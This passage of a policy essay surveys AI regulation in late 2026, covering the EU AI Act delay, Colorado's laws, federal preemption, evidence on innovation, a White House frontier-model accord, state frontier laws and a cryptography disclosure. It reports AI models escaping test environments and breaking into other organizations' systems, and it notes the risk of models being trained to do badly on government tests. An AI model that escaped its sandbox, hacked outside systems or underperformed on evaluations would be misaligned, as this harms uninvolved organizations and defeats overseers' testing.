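| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives legislators' reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. Companies need the standards because the AI Act is written in general terms. It requires representative data, for instance, and a company needs to know how to measure that. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an official European standard.

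The two organizations writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. So a company trying to comply by the original date would have had to guess at much of what regulators wanted.

The delay was partly a failure of planning, since the EU set the deadline before anyone had written the tests. Competition also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, noted that the omnibus came with talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness," but she considered the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not reduce those demands. Supporters of the act object that people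 will go at least 16 more months without its protection. The new date should worry both sides, because most of the standards were still unfinished with little more than a year to go. The Commission had proposed tying the date to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline, but legislators chose a fixed date.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. Providers can keep selling high-risk systems that were lawfully on sale before the deadline, without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private users have no such limit. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years, and would have a reason to avoid significant improvements.

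Although the omnibus was partly a retreat, it added the ban on AI for sexual images. It also gave the European Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an inspection.

### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, though he voiced reservations. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision," such as whether someone got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and the organizations using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by those systems. An organization that used such a system also had to run a risk-management program and assess the system's impact every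 year. If it met these requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care.

The law firm Lathrop GPM noted that businesses objected to the breadth of the risk-management and assessment duties. In August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026. Accounts differ on what stopped the state from enforcing the law. Scace (2026) reported in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court issued a restraining order on April 27, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he would not enforce the law. Both accounts can be true if the court order put his commitment into effect.

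On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk-management program and the impact assessments. An organization that uses software to help make a consequential decision now has to:

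- Tell people beforehand that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public notice.
- Explain an unfavorable decision, and the software's part in it, within 30 days.
- Let the person correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable."
- Keep records for three years.

Developers must tell their customers about a system's intended uses and known limitations, but the law doesn't require testing. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the problem first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Most health-care decisions are exempt.

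Colorado's new law is plainly a retreat on testing, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) views the change favorably. The law does at least require that rejected applicants be told software was involved. Someone who receives an explanation has a much better chance of bringing a discrimination claim, and the law makes clear that developers as well as users can be liable. Legislators therefore gave up most of the rules that apply before any harm occurs but made the rules that apply afterward easier to use.

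The new law is also broader in one respect than the "principal basis" test in the federal memo on high-impact AI. Colorado's test is met if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking job applicants. The definition may include a fixed formula like Robodebt's, though it is less clear whether a state agency counts as "a person doing business in Colorado."

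Enforcement in Colorado may be weak. For the first year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that this is too little. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell who is breaking it.

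Colorado's new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser had to write detailed rules by then and scheduled a hearing for October 26. It is unclear whether he has finished the rules. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start.

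### Washington against the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Senate leaders made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, but governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

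Trump tried again with his executive order of December 11, 2025, which criticized Colorado's first law by name. A president cannot cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides state law only when Congress has passed a statute or an agency has made a rule under one, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* points out that there is still no comprehensive federal AI law. The order therefore relies on indirect methods:

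- Lawsuits. The Justice Department's task force can challenge a state law, but it has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.
- Money. The order told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Courts generally allow such a condition only if Congress authorized it.
- Agencies. Besides the Federal Trade Commission's statement on state laws, the order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. Neither commission can go further than Congress has allowed.

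The threat may still have had some effect, since a state facing a lawsuit and a loss of funds has a reason to compromise. Colorado rewrote its law five months after the order. But businesses had been asking for changes since 2024, and legislators had already delayed the law once, so the order was probably not the only reason for the rewrite. In July 2026, the administration issued a proposal that still singled out the ban on algorithmic discrimination that Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

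The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to publish catastrophic-risk plans and undergo audits. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which offered no replacement, the draft would replace state rules on frontier developers with a federal one. It would probably leave most of Colorado's new law intact, because that law mainly concerns the use of AI. Lawyers would certainly argue about where development ends and use begins, since Colorado also requires documents from developers. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the draft.

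Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be near the top of the new Congress's agenda. The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats will find it much easier to block a bill that only restrains the states than to pass a strict national law. A trade like the one in the draft is the most likely route to a federal statute. Without one, states will probably keep passing AI laws while Washington tries to restrain them, as *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) describes.

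### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot reasonably follow fifty different laws. Colorado requires explanations of decisions, New York City requires bias audits, and since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Each law has its own definitions, and studying them costs a start-up about as much as it costs Microsoft. A big state such as California can also set policy for the whole country, including people who have no vote there, because companies often find it simpler to build one product that satisfies the strictest law.

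Their opponents reply that different laws are a serious problem only if they conflict, and that companies can comply with most of these laws at once. All 50 states have their own data breach notification laws. California's took effect in 2003 and Alabama's in 2018, and the software industry grew enormously in between. The comparison is a little too favorable, because sending a letter after a breach is cheaper than redesigning a model. A better argument is that states can correct one another's mistakes and their own, as Colorado tried to do, while a bad national law would apply everywhere and be harder to change.

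Both sides can accept that one good national law would be better than fifty state laws. They disagree about whether to block state laws before a national one exists. Preemption without a federal standard would reduce companies' legal costs, but it would leave residents of every state with only general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products.

### Does regulation slow innovation?

The main parts of both laws have not taken effect, so evidence on innovation must come from other rules. Critics of regulation most often cite a study of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared, and in the following months the number of new apps fell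 by half.

Many of the lost apps had few users, but nobody can predict which new app will become popular. The researchers therefore used a model of users' choices to estimate the value of the apps that were never made. They concluded that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained. They also compared the store before and after the law without an unaffected store as a control, so other changes in the app market could explain some of the drop.

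The finding applies best to rules that cover everyone. The GDPR covered almost any app that handled Europeans' data, including free ones whose makers could not afford a lawyer. A law requiring a safety assessment of every AI app might well have a similar effect, but a rule for developers with more than $500 million in revenue would not. The AI Act's high-risk duties fall somewhere in between, since they cover a limited list of uses but apply to both small and large companies.

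The GDPR also seems to have helped big companies, which fits Vance's argument that onerous rules favor them. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors and the market for those vendors was 17% more concentrated.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied a different kind of rule in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). In France, many labor regulations apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. If the regulations discourage growth, companies just below that size should have less reason to innovate, and the share of companies with new patents did drop sharply there. When foreign demand for their products rose, most companies patented more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. The researchers estimated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5%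 on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%.

This is strong evidence that a size threshold can hold companies back, but weaker evidence about the effects of safety rules. Labor law raises the cost of growing, while a safety test adds a cost to a particular product. The closest parallel is a rule with a sharp cutoff, such as the AI Act's lighter fines for smaller firms. A $500 million revenue threshold should discourage few companies, because few are close to it and avoiding having to publish a safety plan would rarely be worth giving up that much growth. The researchers also found that the French rules reduced minor improvements but not radical inventions.

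The available cost figures for the AI Act itself are forecasts. The Commission estimates that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). That is 1.2% to 2% of a year's sales for a company with one system and a turnover of €2 million, but a trivial amount for a large bank. A 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Many makers of medical devices already have such a system, but a software start-up may not. If these estimates are roughly right, the act will be a real burden for small companies that sell high-risk systems and a minor one for nearly everyone else. Neither estimate includes the loss from products that companies never develop because of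 the rules, which Janssen and her colleagues tried to measure.

### When rules help a market

A rule can also create a market by settling what buyers can rely on. In 1987 the European Community required its members to reserve radio frequencies for a single digital mobile-phone system, which became GSM. Phones then worked across borders, manufacturers could sell the same model everywhere, and Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders while American networks used several incompatible systems. GSM was a standard for compatibility rather than safety, but a shared safety test could similarly save each hospital from evaluating every diagnostic tool on its own.

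The effect of rules on innovation seems to depend on the type of rule. In a 2017 study of German companies, Knut Blind, Sören Petersen and Cesare Riillo compared government regulation with formal standards, which industry mostly writes and companies can choose to follow. In highly uncertain markets, regulation was associated with less efficient innovation and standards with more. In more settled markets, the pattern was reversed. The AI market is highly uncertain, so the result favors standards over detailed legal requirements for now. It also supports the AI Act's approach of leaving much of the technical detail to standards bodies, though this can help companies only once the standards exist.

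### Why Europe is behind

Critics of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict rules and no company to rival OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the AI Act can't have created this gap, because American companies were already far ahead when it entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk duties still do not apply. Developers may have held back earlier because they expected the rules, or because of the GDPR, which had been in force since 2018.

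Other causes are easier to document. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that funds in the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, a serious handicap for data centers. Although the EU is nominally a single market, a start-up expanding across it has to deal with 27 legal systems and 24 official languages. Draghi blamed regulation too, including overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act.

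Britain offers a rough comparison. It left the EU before the AI Act and has no similar law, yet it has not produced an independent rival to the American laboratories. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI company, in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect and a decade before the AI Act. The sale gave DeepMind access to far more money and computing power than British investors were offering.

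## Frontier models and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and EU regulators have been able to fine them since August 2026. The United States has no national equivalent. The federal government relies on a June 2026 order that invites developers to show it their models early, and on the accord that six companies signed in September. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

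Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the president can meet with most of them at once, which he could not do with the thousands of employers that use hiring software. But a failure in a frontier model could also hurt far more people.

### Early access under the June order

Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on June 2, two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it might stifle innovation. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a new model. The final version allows 30, which the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called "a minor win for the tech industry."

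The White House order sets out a process with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. Its director decides which ones are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
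4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The developer can decline at every step. If the government's testers find something alarming, the order gives them no power to stop the release. The threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

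Officials finished the detailed framework by their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The risk that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test questions is a decent reason to keep them secret, but it does not justify withholding which kinds of model the framework covers or what a participating company has to do.

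Some lawyers doubt that the arrangement is really voluntary. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. If he is right, the United States has some of the burdens of licensing without the main benefits. Developers cannot read the standard before building a model, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally.

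### The accord and its deadlines

The accord followed a series of break-ins by AI models. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino. Basu noted a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

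Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a White House state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he spoke there with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and then circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch.

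Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The text is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- Monitoring of what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems.
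- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent directors that receives the auditors' reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended," according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply public accounting standards and answer to a regulator, and AI auditing does not yet have comparable standards or a comparable regulator.

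The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same date.

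The auditors have no deadline, and nobody has promised to publish their findings. The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own, although the accord commits them to meet regularly to work on common ones.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but the board could not fine anyone without a statute. Existing law might partly make up for this. If a company announced an audit and never carried it out, the Federal Trade Commission or a state could sue it for deception, much like the suits over OpenAI's safety claims. But the accord mostly describes what companies "should" do,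 and a company that admitted it had missed a deadline would not have deceived anyone.

The people who signed the accord disagree about how much it settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it "a start," while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Three state laws

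California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | White House accord | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers |
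| Main duties | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit |
| Who checks | Company staff, hired auditor, directors | State emergency office and attorney general | State regulators and attorney general | State officials and independent auditors |
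| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
| Start | Deadlines of December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The state laws are binding but not strict. None requires a regulator's approval before release or sets a test that a model must pass. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold and trivial for Google. The EU can fine the same developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The state laws probably work mainly by forcing companies to put their plans in writing, because a company that ignores its own published framework breaks the law, and an employee can report it without being fired.

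The accord is broader than California's law in one respect: it directly addresses models that break into other companies' servers, because it was written just after the break-ins. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

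Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars to train a model before selling anything, and it would be exempt from California's heavier duties. A federal statute that overrode state rules on developing models could remove all of these duties.

### Harm to people outside the deal

A school that buys a bad AI tutor harms its own students, and their parents can complain to the school. But the organizations that AI models hacked in 2026 had not bought or agreed to anything, and they did not know a test was under way. Some of the damage happened during testing, before any release, so even a strict review of finished models would not have prevented it.

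Liability gives a developer some reason to protect outsiders, but the incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. For example, a developer worth $200 billion might expect to gain $3 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance that the release leads to $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society loses on average. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion and it expects to come out $1 billion ahead. Even perfect courts would not change that result, but a required precaution could, as could compulsory insurance if any insurer would sell it.

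The argument does not settle the matter, because the result in this example depends on the probability of disaster. At a 0.1% chance, the expected damage falls to $1 billion and the early release is worthwhile for everyone. Regulators of driverless cars have decades of crash records, but nobody has a comparable way to tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.1% risk, so people can reasonably disagree about the rule even if they accept the arithmetic.

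A second part of the security argument is that some mistakes cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted it online, and Meta had no way to retrieve it. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it cannot erase what users have already learned from it. California could let Waymo onto its freeways and later order it off, but nobody can recall a published model or a method of attack.

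### The cryptography disclosure

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

Most online security depends on mathematical problems that people believe are too hard to solve in a practical amount of time. If an AI model finds a shortcut, anyone who learns it can use it against banks, hospitals and private citizens, including people who have never used a chatbot. An attacker can also record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to decrypt them becomes available.

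The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for judging this danger. Let *x* be the number of years the information has to stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safer cryptography, and *z* the years until attackers can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out. A hospital that needs ten years of secrecy for its records and five years to replace its systems is safe only if attackers need at least 15 years.

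AI discoveries can shorten *z* without warning. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, while the US standards agency's 2024 draft schedule gave everyone else until 2035. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, one of them might find the same weaknesses by the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough because the seven-month figure comes from general benchmarks, and a mathematical discovery may depend partly on luck. The weaknesses may also be too slow or expensive to exploit. The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that they did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

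Supporters of the permissive approach can fairly claim this episode as a success. No regulator ordered the companies to come forward or keep quiet. By December 2 the NSA was urging operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch. A day later the administration and the signatories repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. A badly written disclosure law might have led to a worse outcome, for example by requiring the companies to publish their findings before anyone could prepare.

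But the outcome depended on two companies' choices. A third developer might have sold the method or published it for the prestige, as mathematicians normally do with a new result. No public rule appears to require the next developer to tell anyone or to keep the details private. California's law probably doesn't, since a mathematical discovery in a laboratory is not yet an incident. The June order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but joining it is voluntary, and a flaw in the mathematics takes much longer to fix than a bug in one program.

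A narrow rule would close most of this gap. It could require a developer whose model finds a serious weakness in widely used cryptography to report it confidentially to a named agency and withhold the method for a fixed period. Anthropic and OpenAI would have lost nothing under this rule, because they did both anyway.

### How earlier promises held up

The accord follows earlier commitments of the same kind. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and eight more followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Some of the promises called for outside oversight,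 but O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord also does not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly on security, so the scores probably understate how well the companies behaved, but they show how little an outsider could verify two years later.

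A company can let a promise slip without openly abandoning it, as Google did. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British legislators accused it of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

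In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a more important promise. It had committed unilaterally, in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

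Anthropic's reasoning matches the model of racing developers. A law that made every American developer pause at the same point would remove much of its reason for backing out, but not the worry about Chinese developers. Supporters of rapid deployment can therefore cite the episode too.

Companies do sometimes keep costly promises. In the same week, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, even though doing so put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. An outsider reading both policies in January 2026 could hardly have predicted which one would last.

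### Proposals to slow down or stop

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a shared version of the promise, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move as safety improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

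They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. An agreement might then bar anyone from training a model to a perplexity below 4 until an evaluator has accepted the safeguards.

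Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer could double a model's measured perplexity without making it less capable by halving the probability it reports for each right word. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

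These objections are serious, but they apply more to the yardstick than to the idea of agreed limits. The proposal has other gaps. Someone outside the companies would have to do the measuring, and competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law unless the government approves the arrangement.

Others do not trust the companies to pace themselves. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February change of policy. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people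 who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agree on little beyond their criticism of Anthropic.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The quotations are embarrassing for the companies, but the case faces serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under California's unfair competition law generally has to show that it has already lost money or property, and this suit mostly concerns a future danger. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate.

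### Rules that go out of date

Opponents of binding rules argue that AI changes too quickly for statutes to keep up. BBB National Programs made a general version of this point about agencies, and Governor Gavin Newsom made a more specific one in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's current law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

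A year later he signed SB 53, which relies less on fixed technical requirements. Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Another objection, which Vice President Vance raised in Paris, is that rules protect dominant companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. This is a good argument against requiring every developer to get an expensive license, but a weak one against the state laws, which exempt small developers from most requirements.

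Voluntary arrangements can favor incumbents too. The head of one of the largest AI companies drafted the accord, and the signatories will help write standards that auditors and future legislators may adopt. Under the June order, developers and officials decide together which "trusted partners" see a powerful model first, and a start-up left off the list has no published criteria to cite in its favor. A duty to report a break-in by a model, or a newly broken cipher, would not give established companies this advantage. It would need no threshold of size or computing power, and a start-up would have to do almost nothing until it had something to report.
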